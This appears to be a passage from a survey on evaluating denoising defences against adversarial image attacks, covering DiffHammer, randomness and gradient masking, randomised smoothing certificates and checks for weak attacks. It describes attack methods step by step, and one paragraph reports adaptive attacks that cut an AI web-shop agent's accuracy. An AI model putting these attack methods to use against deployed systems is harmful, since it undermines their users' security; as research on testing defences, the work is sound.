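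For an image purifier, the defender still has to decide how to choose the seed. If the seed depends on the exact pixel values, an attacker can get a new draw by changing one pixel by one step. An attacker who learns a seed shared by every image can design a change for those draws.

### DiffHammer's objection to averaged gradients

Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over many random draws, as in EOT, works only if a single change to the image can fool the classifier under most of those draws.

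Suppose brightening a region by six steps fools the classifier under half the draws, and darkening it by six steps fools it under the other half. The two gradients cancel, so an attack that averages them may leave the region unchanged and never fool the classifier. An attack that picked one direction would succeed half the time. Wang and colleagues call this the gradient dilemma. They prove that averaging does worse than attacking one group of draws when the best attacks on the two groups are far enough apart.

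Their attack, DiffHammer, therefore looks for the largest group of draws that one change can fool. Each step goes as follows:

1. Purify the current image with ten different draws, and record the classifier's loss and its gradient at each purified image.
2. Estimate which draws a single change could fool together, and give those draws more weight.
3. Combine the ten gradients using these weights.
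4. Carry the combined gradient back through one representative run of the purifier, and use the result to update the image.

The last step saves a lot of time. Going back through all ten runs took about ten times as long and lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary PGD with averaged gradients left DiffPure with 52.73% average accuracy and 31.05% worst-case accuracy over ten runs. With DiffHammer, the figures were 42.54% and 22.66%. But they were 45.64% and 25.20% with another comparison attack, which averages gradients and adds random image transformations meant to improve transfer. Choosing among the draws may therefore matter less than the comparison with PGD suggests.

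### The reply by Kassis and colleagues

Kassis and colleagues dispute that the draws fall into fixed groups. As their theorem about steering the diffusion model implies, changing the input changes what the purifier does under every draw, so an attack with accurate gradients can turn a draw that resists it into one that fails. They also found errors in the gradients that DiffHammer's code computed. They corrected these and compared DiffHammer with a standard attack, AutoAttack, on 256 images, using ten draws for the gradients and ten for scoring:

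| Purifier and attack | Worst case over ten runs | Majority vote over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, standard attack | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP, standard attack | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 7.81% | 25.39% |

With corrected gradients, the standard attack reached a lower worst-case score than DiffHammer had originally reported. When the defences classified by vote, the two attacks performed about equally well on DiffPure, and DiffHammer did clearly worse on GDMP. This is good evidence that averaging isn't the main obstacle.

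The worst-case result for DiffPure is less favourable to Kassis and colleagues' argument. They dismiss the gap between 17.19% and 10.16% as random variation, but it amounts to 18 images out of 256. Two equally strong attacks would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, even if they were tested on separate samples of images. A possible explanation is that DiffHammer is good at finding changes that work for some random draws, which is enough to succeed under worst-case scoring but not when the draws are put to a vote.

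The theoretical arguments are also compatible, because an averaged gradient can correctly give the direction in which the average loss rises fastest from the current image and still lead the attack to a point where the gradients cancel, even though a better attack exists elsewhere within the budget.

### Failures that happen by luck

Both teams score the image at every step of the attack and count the attack as successful if any run of the defence fails. With 100 steps and ten runs per step, the defence may have to succeed 1,000 times on one image. If each run failed 0.5% of the time for reasons unrelated to the attack, the defence would fail at least once on 99% of images. But an attacker who submitted one of those images ten times would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

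The 17.19% figure therefore probably makes DiffPure look weaker than it would be against an attacker who submits one finished image ten times. It is a better estimate for an attacker who can submit hundreds of slightly different versions. Majority votes are less affected, because chance alone rarely makes most of the runs fail together.

Du, Hill and Cai, in *MEFA*, object to counting the first failure for this reason. They save the attacked images and score them separately with fresh draws. Their target is the average output of the classifier over all possible draws, which they estimate with 50 runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they compared this with single runs for DiffPure's type of purifier, under their own attack and under DiffAttack, an older one:

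| | One run | Average of 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.00% | 93.33% |
| DiffAttack | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Attack by Du, Hill and Cai | 45.69% | 42.75% |

Averaging raised accuracy under the weaker attack and lowered it under the stronger one. This is expected, because combining runs by vote makes the more common outcome more certain. An evaluator who tests a voting defence only with a weak attack will therefore overstate the benefit of voting.

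Fifty fresh runs are enough to estimate a vote fairly well, but they can't rule out rare failures. If the defence doesn't fail on an image in any of the 50 runs, its failure rate on that image could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who submitted the image ten times would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Smooth changes that defeat the vote

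Under the 8/255 limit, voting gives DiffPure some protection. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the purifier's noise, which easily hides changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next. If neighbouring pixels change together, the noise tends to average out over the region while the changes add up. Their smooth, or low-frequency, attack makes such changes by adapting a method for removing watermarks from images.

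The attack passes the image through a chain of blurring filters. An ordinary filter treats every pixel in the same way, but these have separate weights for each pixel, which the attacker adjusts. The attacker also adds a change $\delta$ to the image before filtering, and the filters spread it over neighbouring pixels. Writing $F_w$ for the whole chain with weights $w$, the attack solves

$$\min_{w,\,\delta}\;\; \ell\big(F_w(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;+\; c\,\max\big\{\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x,\,F_w(x+\delta)\big) - 0.05,\; 0\big\}$$

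The first term can be the average probability that the defended system gives the correct label. The second is a penalty, weighted by $c$, that applies only when the perceptual difference from the original exceeds 0.05. The attack discards any result that exceeds this limit.

This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.73% with one classifier and 3.13% with another, even with voting over 128 purifications. On ImageNet, its accuracy was zero with all three classifiers tested. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.39%. When DiffPure was placed before an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was still only 0.78%.

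Since the smooth attack has no pixel limit, these scores aren't comparable with the 39.45% and don't show that voting fails at 8/255.

### What happens when the draws are fixed

To find out how much of a purifier's score depends on the attacker not knowing the random draws, Liu and Wei compared attacks with unknown and fixed draws on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, draws unknown | 71.9% |
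| PGD with EOT, draws unknown | 59.3% |
| PGD, draws fixed and known | 23.7% |

Clean accuracy was about 86% whether or not the draws were fixed. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the draws lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5% under an attack that used BPDA.

They also compared the directions of the attacks. A correlation of 1 means that two attacks change the image in the same direction. The correlation between the EOT attack and the best attack they found for a given draw averaged only 0.17, and the correlation between attacks built for two different draws was 0.08. Unrelated random directions in a CIFAR-10 image typically have a correlation of about 0.02, so the attacks are related, but only weakly.

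Liu and Wei conclude that EOT is in effect a transfer attack, because it is optimised against the average of many draws and then tested on one it hasn't seen. To explain why a low correlation matters, they propose that an attack succeeds when its component along the most damaging direction passes a threshold. For an attack with a correlation of 0.17, that component is only 17% of the attack's length. When they gradually turned random changes towards the adversarial direction on an undefended classifier, accuracy dropped abruptly, as expected from a threshold. Attacks on the purifier also reduced accuracy more when their correlation was higher, but no attack made without knowing the draw had a correlation above about 0.2.

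They split the measured score into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with fixed draws} + \text{randomness residual}$$

Under EOT, this is 59.3%, the sum of 23.7% and 35.6%. Liu and Wei regard the 23.7% as genuine and explain it by the purifier's compression rate. They attribute the remaining 35.6% to gradient masking.

Liu and colleagues independently reached a similar result and tested which draws matter. They compared a purifier that draws noise only at the start with one that also draws noise at every denoising step. When the attacker knew the starting noise, the first lost nearly all its robustness and the second kept a significant part. The second lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew all the draws. If the starting noise worked mainly by drowning out the attack, knowing it should have affected the two purifiers similarly. (The 62.11% that Kassis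 and colleagues attribute to this team's attack on DiffPure matches the team's score for a version fine-tuned on adversarial changes. In the same table, plain DiffPure scores 55.96%.)

An earlier test by Lucas and colleagues led them to the opposite conclusion, that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. They reported that DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise, compared with 88% for the random version. But 88% is close to DiffPure's clean accuracy, so their attack can hardly have worked on the random version. They also treated the starting noise as the only random part, although standard DiffPure draws more noise while denoising. If those later draws remained random, the 67% partly reflects protection from randomness, which the test was meant to remove.

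### Is fresh randomness a legitimate secret?

The fixed-draw results raise the question of whether a defence deserves credit for random draws that the attacker can't predict. Carlini and colleagues count fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, and Athalye and colleagues list it among the details that a threat model may reveal or keep secret. On this view, scoring a defence against an attacker who knows the draws assumes information that a real attacker wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues go further and suggest deliberately making the attacker's gradients more variable. In their preliminary tests, adding more random steps to the purifier improved its robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

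One argument against randomness is that it can make a defence look strong by making it hard to attack well. Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness and makes weaknesses harder to find. They recommend that developers avoid it where possible and, if they use it, also test a deterministic version. The results for DiffPure partly support this view, because better attacks kept lowering its score even though the attacker didn't know the random draws.

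But not all of the residual is masking. In the example with three classifiers, the attacker wins every time if they know the draw and a third of the time if they don't. More computing can't improve on a third, because no permitted change fools two classifiers at once. The gap between 0% and 67% is therefore real protection against a single attempt. Similarly, the low correlation of 0.17 doesn't prove that EOT is a poor attack on the random system. The best change for one draw may be almost useless for the others, so an attacker who can't predict the draw has no reason to use it.

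The 35.6 points that Liu and Wei attribute to randomness therefore come partly from real uncertainty about the draws and partly from the weakness of the attack, and fixing the draws doesn't separate the two effects. Only stronger attacks, run with the draws unknown, can show how much of the residual is masking.

Some researchers have proposed giving the defence a secret key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a classifier that uses such a key to transform its input, so the defender knows something the attacker doesn't, but concedes that keeping the key secret may not be easy. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also transforms the image with a key, and the defender can replace a leaked key by retraining the model. An attacker may be able to steal or estimate a fixed key,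 but gains nothing by resubmitting the same image. If the defence uses fresh noise each time instead, there is no lasting secret to steal, but the attacker gets another chance to succeed with every submission.

The comparison with cryptography also leaves out how likely a guess is to succeed. A good encryption key withstands billions of guesses, whereas a prepared image may beat DiffPure in a tenth or a half of its attempts. Unpredictable noise is therefore a reasonable secret if attackers get only one try, but a poor one if they can keep trying. An evaluator can fairly base the main claim on unknown draws, as long as the test allows as many attempts as an attacker would get in deployment. The fixed-draw score can then show how much protection would be lost if the draws became predictable.

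## Proving robustness with a denoiser and added noise

Robust accuracy measured with attacks can only fall as the attacks improve. One kind of denoising defence has a score that later attacks can't lower, because a theorem guarantees that no change to the input below a certain ℓ2 size, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction. Finding this radius doesn't require attacking the defence, so a weak attack or a masked gradient can't inflate it.

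The method is randomised smoothing. Others had proposed it earlier with weaker guarantees, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new one:

1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise to each, with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel value.
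2. Run $f$ on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

With unlimited copies, the result is the smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Let $p$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning label, and suppose $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

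$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value has a 99% chance of falling below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 1.16 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.64 when $p$ is 0.9. As $p$ approaches one half, the radius shrinks to zero.

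The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 28.

### Why a small change can't overturn the vote

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who adds a change $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label can't lose much of its share of the copies, and the proof gives the largest possible loss.

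All we know about $f$ is that it gives the winning label to a share $p$ of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues ask which $f$ with that property would be worst for the defender. It is one that puts all its other answers as far as possible in the direction of the attack, where the moving cloud will run into them. This worst case is a linear classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For a share $p$ of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ away from the clean image. After the attack, the share on the near side is

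$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a linear classifier returns the correct class with probability $p > 1/2$ when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input. If an attacker shifts the input by $\delta$ straight towards the decision boundary, this probability stays above one half until the shifted input reaches the boundary, at $\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For any other classifier with the same $p$, the probability after the same size of shift is at least as high.

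Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the linear classifier fails just beyond this one. A neural network is usually not the worst case, so its true radius may be larger.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size and can even use randomness of its own.

### Estimating $p$ from a finite number of runs

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to count how often $f$ returns it. They then replace $p$ with a lower confidence bound that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true $p$. If the bound isn't above one half, the procedure abstains.

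Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies get the winning label. If $p$ were exactly 0.99, the certified radius would be 1.16. With 1,000 copies, the lower bound on $p$ is about 0.976, which reduces the radius to 0.99. With 100,000 copies, the radius would be only about 0.02 smaller than 1.16.

The radius is limited even when all $n$ copies agree. The bound is then $0.001^{1/n}$, which allows a radius of about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. Certifying a much larger radius therefore requires more noise, and $f$ has to recognise the picture despite it.

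### Putting a denoiser after the noise

An ordinary classifier was not trained on such noisy images and gets most of them wrong, so $p$ is low. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier. The denoiser and classifier together serve as $f$, and the theorem applies unchanged.

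The denoiser's task is easier here than in other purifiers because it only has to remove Gaussian noise of a strength the defender chose, not the adversarial change. The guarantee holds even if the denoiser is poor, but $p$ is then lower and the radius smaller.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. Salman and colleagues found that adding a denoiser to an ordinary ImageNet classifier raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% at radius 0.5, and from 0% to 14% at radius 1.0. Training the classifier on noisy images, instead of leaving it unchanged, gave substantially higher certified accuracy: 52% at radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 1.0.

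On CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer worked better than training it to minimise squared pixel error. Liao and colleagues had found the same for denoisers that remove attacks. Salman and colleagues also trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, so that it would work with a model whose weights they couldn't see. This gave a certified accuracy of 31% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They used the same approach with commercial image classifiers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

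### Off-the-shelf diffusion models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. As in DiffPure, the diffusion model expects the picture to be faded by a factor $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ as well as made noisy. The defence therefore looks for the time $t$ at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

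with $\sigma$ measured on the diffusion model's own pixel scale. It multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, has the model estimate the clean image in one step, and passes the estimate to an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, this certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, 14 points more than any earlier method.

Diffusion models make better pictures in many steps than in one, but the fresh noise at each step leads to more invented detail. Carlini and colleagues show examples where the many-step result looks sharper but depicts something else, while the one-step result is blurry but mostly faithful. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids some of this invented detail. On CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

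Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. A model that Carlini and colleagues trained only on $\sigma = 0.5$ gave 60.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with that much noise, compared with 72.3% for one trained on the full range.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

At high noise levels, the denoiser's own mistakes become the main problem. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the one-step output as

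$$\hat{x} = x + \sigma\,(\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon})$$

where $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the model's estimate of the noise. Any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by $\sigma$. They search for noise that makes this error as misleading as possible, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
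|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best result before diffusion models, at each radius | 57% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row is based on only 100 images, so each figure in it has a margin of error of about nine points. In the same paper, fine-tuning on ordinary random noise scored one to seven points lower at these radii, and that gap is a fairer measure of what the new training adds. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of images at radius 1.0.

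Another way to improve certified accuracy is to choose $\sigma$ separately for each image, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) do in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. A fixed $\sigma$ favours some radii over others. When Carlini and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$ on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5 and zero at 1.0. With $\sigma = 1$, it was 42.0% at radius 1.0 but only 50.0% at 0.5. An attacker might try to change the choice of $\sigma$, so Sun and colleagues use one smoothed model to pick $\sigma$ and another to classify, and certify both. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chances of a false certificate add up. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6–20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

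The main alternative to smoothing adds no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network whose output provably can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes, so the certified radius can be calculated from the winning class's lead. The largest model, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.0, with 41.0% clean accuracy. Smoothing certifies far more images at that radius, but a LipNeXt certificate takes only one run of the network and has no risk of sampling error.

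### Computation and clean accuracy

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a GPU to certify one ImageNet image. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies of an image per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

A deployed system doesn't have to certify every input. The developer can certify a test set once and use a vote over fewer noisy copies for everyday predictions. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet picture, reached 65% accuracy and abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Certifying a particular input still takes the extra computation. *RRISE* (2026) describes ways to reduce this computation, such as using fewer copies for easy inputs, but says that sampling for each input is still hard to fit into applications that need quick answers.

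Hu and colleagues also object that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more copies. They seem to overstate the need for more copies. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% agreement among 100,000 copies, reducing the chance to one in a million shortens the radius by only about 0.01. Cohen and colleagues also found that changing this chance had little effect on certified accuracy.

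The loss of clean accuracy is harder to avoid. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used gets 88.6% of images right on its own, but inside the smoothed system its accuracy fell to 82.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. Choosing the noise for each image helps, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as a method that certifies robustness only to small attacks and reduces accuracy on legitimate inputs.

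### An ℓ2 certificate against an ℓ∞ attack

Most of the attack results for purifiers use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values in an image by that much, the change has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the radius of 1.16 in the example. To certify 1.74 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier would have to give the same label to more than 99.97% of the noisy copies. A radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ attacks only up to about 5/255.

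The gap widens with the number of pixel values. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers an ℓ∞ change of less than one brightness step. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

Changing the noise distribution doesn't solve this. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise distribution that gives an ℓ∞ guarantee for every base classifier needs a variance that grows in proportion to the number of values in the image. They conclude that the noise hides the image once the image is large enough. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that the guarantee from Gaussian noise has close to the best possible scaling with dimension. According to *Adversarial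 Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing gets its best ℓ∞ results by converting an ℓ2 radius.

Cohen and colleagues' partial reply is that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a 224 × 224 picture shows the same scene as a 56 × 56 one, each pixel in the smaller picture corresponds to 16 in the larger, and averaging those 16 cuts the noise to a quarter. In principle this offsets the growth that Blum and colleagues describe, but accuracy on ImageNet has already dropped to 60.0% at $\sigma = 1$, and a radius of 6.1 would need noise about twice as strong, even with a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies.

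The gap between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ guarantees is manageable for inputs with few values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a language model that classifies network traffic, where the attacker controls about 14 features. On one dataset, certified accuracy was 76.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 and 69.4% at 0.187. The larger radius covers an ℓ∞ change of 0.05 across all of those features.

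### Certified inputs can still be wrong

A certificate shows that the label won't change for nearby inputs, but the label may still be wrong. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that always returns the same label with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, even though most of the labels are wrong.

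Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, because it counts only images the model labels correctly. A deployed system has no correct labels to check against. If an attacker makes a change larger than the clean image's radius, the attacked image may get a wrong label and a certificate for that label. Cullen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the input. They also recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker can use them to narrow the search for adversarial examples.

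Small rotations and shifts usually fall outside an ℓ2 guarantee too. Kassis and colleagues similarly note that some changes exceed the certified radius but are still too subtle for people to notice.

### Running the same denoiser once

The theorem protects the majority label over many noisy copies. Inside the certified radius, it promises only that each run returns that label with a probability above one half. A system that adds noise, denoises and classifies once can therefore fail often on an image that the vote gets right. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, with the winning label correct, the formula from the proof gives these worst cases:

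| ℓ2 length of the attack | One run is right, at least | Ten separate runs are all right, at least | Vote with unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% | Right |
| 0.5 | 91% | 38% | Right |
| 1.0 | 63% | 1% | Right |
| 1.16 | 50% | 0.1% | No guarantee |

If the system answers from single runs, an attack of length 0.5, less than half the certified radius, may still have a 62% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in ten submissions of the image. In practice, the number of votes is also limited, so near the edge of the radius an attacker can make the vote too close to call and force the system to abstain.

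DiffPure begins by adding Gaussian noise, as smoothing does, and everything after that depends only on the noisy image and fresh random draws. A vote over many DiffPure runs could therefore be certified. But its usual noise setting for CIFAR-10 corresponds to a $\sigma$ of only about 0.17, so even 100,000 unanimous runs would certify a radius of about 0.65, well short of the 1.74 that an attack at 8/255 can reach. The theorem in this form doesn't apply to purifiers that use the original input to guide the denoising, because the attacker's change can then also affect the output without passing through the noise.

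## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Most denoising defences have no robustness certificate, or only one for changes much smaller than the perturbation budget of interest, so evaluators have to estimate their robustness by attacking them. If an attack fails, evaluators can check whether it was too weak by running it in cases where they already know what the result should be.

### A checklist for the attack

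The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 recommend most of these checks.

| Check | Why it works | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the change | The attacker can swap the picture for one of another class, so accuracy should reach zero | Some images survive |
| Add steps and random starts | An attack that has done all it can won't improve | Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops |
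| Compare PGD with a one-step attack | PGD can correct its direction at every step | One step does more damage |
| Compare white-box attacks with transfer and query attacks | A white-box attacker can run those attacks too | An attacker who knows less does more damage |
| Compare an adaptive attack with an oblivious one | An attacker who knows the defence can ignore that knowledge | The oblivious attack does as much damage or more |
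| Add random noise of the same size | Random changes rarely point in a damaging direction | Noise does about as much damage as the attack |
| Compare with clean accuracy | The attacker may leave the image alone | The attack raises accuracy |
| Remove the denoiser and attack again | The difference is what the denoiser contributes | The score hardly changes |
| Attack a well-studied defence with the same code | Its true score is roughly known | It scores far above or below the published figure |

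The first check works for any denoiser, however complicated. If an attack can change each pixel by up to half the pixel range, it can turn every image the same grey, so a system with ten equally common classes can't be right more than 10% of the time on average. A higher score proves that the attack missed changes that would have lowered it.

A weak attack can pass the second check more easily. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on four robust models with seven different step sizes. The loss often levelled off after a few steps, at a lower value than a better attack reached. A flat curve therefore shows only that this attack has stopped improving, so the evaluator should also vary the step size and the loss function.

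Lin and colleagues recently measured the gap between oblivious and adaptive attacks on an AI agent that reads web-shop pages. Under an oblivious attack, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Adaptive attacks through each defence lowered accuracy to 8.3% and 12.1%. The margins of error are wide, at 8 to 12 points either way, but the ranges for the two kinds of attack don't overlap. They averaged over only two noise draws per step, so using more draws could probably lower the 12.1% further.

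### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can go wrong and, for each, a measurement that detects it automatically.

| Problem | Measurement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable gradient | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many gradients, as in EOT |
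| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best image found |
| Stopping too early | The last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Wrong target | The image fools the attacker's stand-in but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Getting stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

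The third problem is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the image from the last step even if only an earlier image had fooled the model. The evaluator has to save the image that succeeded and, if the purifier is randomised, score it again with fresh random draws in case it succeeded by luck.

Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, since a problem shown by either one would make the run useless. After the attack they check the next three, fix any problems, and repeat the attack on the affected images. If it still fails and none of the five indicators is triggered, they remove the limit on perturbation size and try again.

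They applied this procedure to seven defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. Reported accuracies of 32–95% fell to 0–9%, measured on 100 images each. For one JPEG defence, the original evaluation had used images created by attacking the classifier without the compression. The full system classified 74% of these images correctly. The "wrong target" indicator flagged this evaluation, and attacking the full system with PGD and BPDA reduced accuracy to 1%. A more sophisticated attack on the classifier alone still left 51% or 70%, depending on the loss, so attacking the right system mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

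Another of the seven, k-winners-take-all, has a loss that jumps around as the image changes. An attack that took more steps and averaged the gradient over 2,000 random changes to the input lowered the defence's accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still signalled problems with the attack on some images, so the true accuracy under attack is probably lower.

An alarm doesn't always mean that the score is badly wrong. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust classifiers, and the unlimited attack failed on some images for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for the five classifiers where the attack failed on two to five images out of ten. An attack can fail far from the original image and still search well within 8/255. For one of these five, Croce and Hein had also tried two attacks that search quite differently, and these lowered its accuracy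 by only 0.01 points. The sixth classifier is more suspicious, because the unlimited attack failed on all ten images and the reported accuracy was 90%.

An evaluation that raises no alarms doesn't prove that the defence is robust either. Pintor and colleagues point out that the indicators detect only known problems, just as software tests can't show that a program has no bugs.

### Planting examples that the attack must find

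An evaluator can also build a version of the defence that is certain to have adversarial examples, and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image that are well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more copies exactly at its limit.
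2. Run all the copies through the defended classifier up to its last layer, and record the features that it computes.
3. Train a new last layer that answers 0 for the inner copies and 1 for those at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class system, starting from the clean image. The copies at the limit get the answer 1, so the attack has at least one adversarial example to find.
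5. Try about as many random changes as the attack had steps, to see how often blind guessing succeeds.

The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. A pass means little if random guessing does almost as well, so the evaluator has to adjust the difficulty, adding inner copies to make the test harder or copies at the limit to make it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that rate on any version, or barely beats random guessing, it has failed the test.

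Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen defences with weak published evaluations, and the original attack failed it for eleven. In one case, the attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack, which altered the model. After the researchers froze these averages and increased the attack steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

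The two weak evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. In one, the attack worked, but the developers aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test can't reveal this mistake, because the new two-class system always labels the clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test harder.

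An attack can also fail the test and still break the defence. This happened with four of the improved attacks, which suggests that even stronger ones exist. A low test score is therefore a reason to distrust a high robust accuracy, but not a successful attack.

The test suits a deterministic denoiser, which can stay in front of the classifier throughout. With a randomised purifier, a planted copy may get the answer 1 in one run and 0 in the next, so the guarantee is lost. Fixing the random draws restores the guarantee, but the test no longer measures how well the attack handles randomness. The evaluator could instead plant copies that get the answer 1 in nearly all of many runs.

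### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed suite, combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the usual classification loss. It is a version of PGD that starts with large steps. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size if progress has slowed, and returns to the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
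- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's class scores but no gradients.

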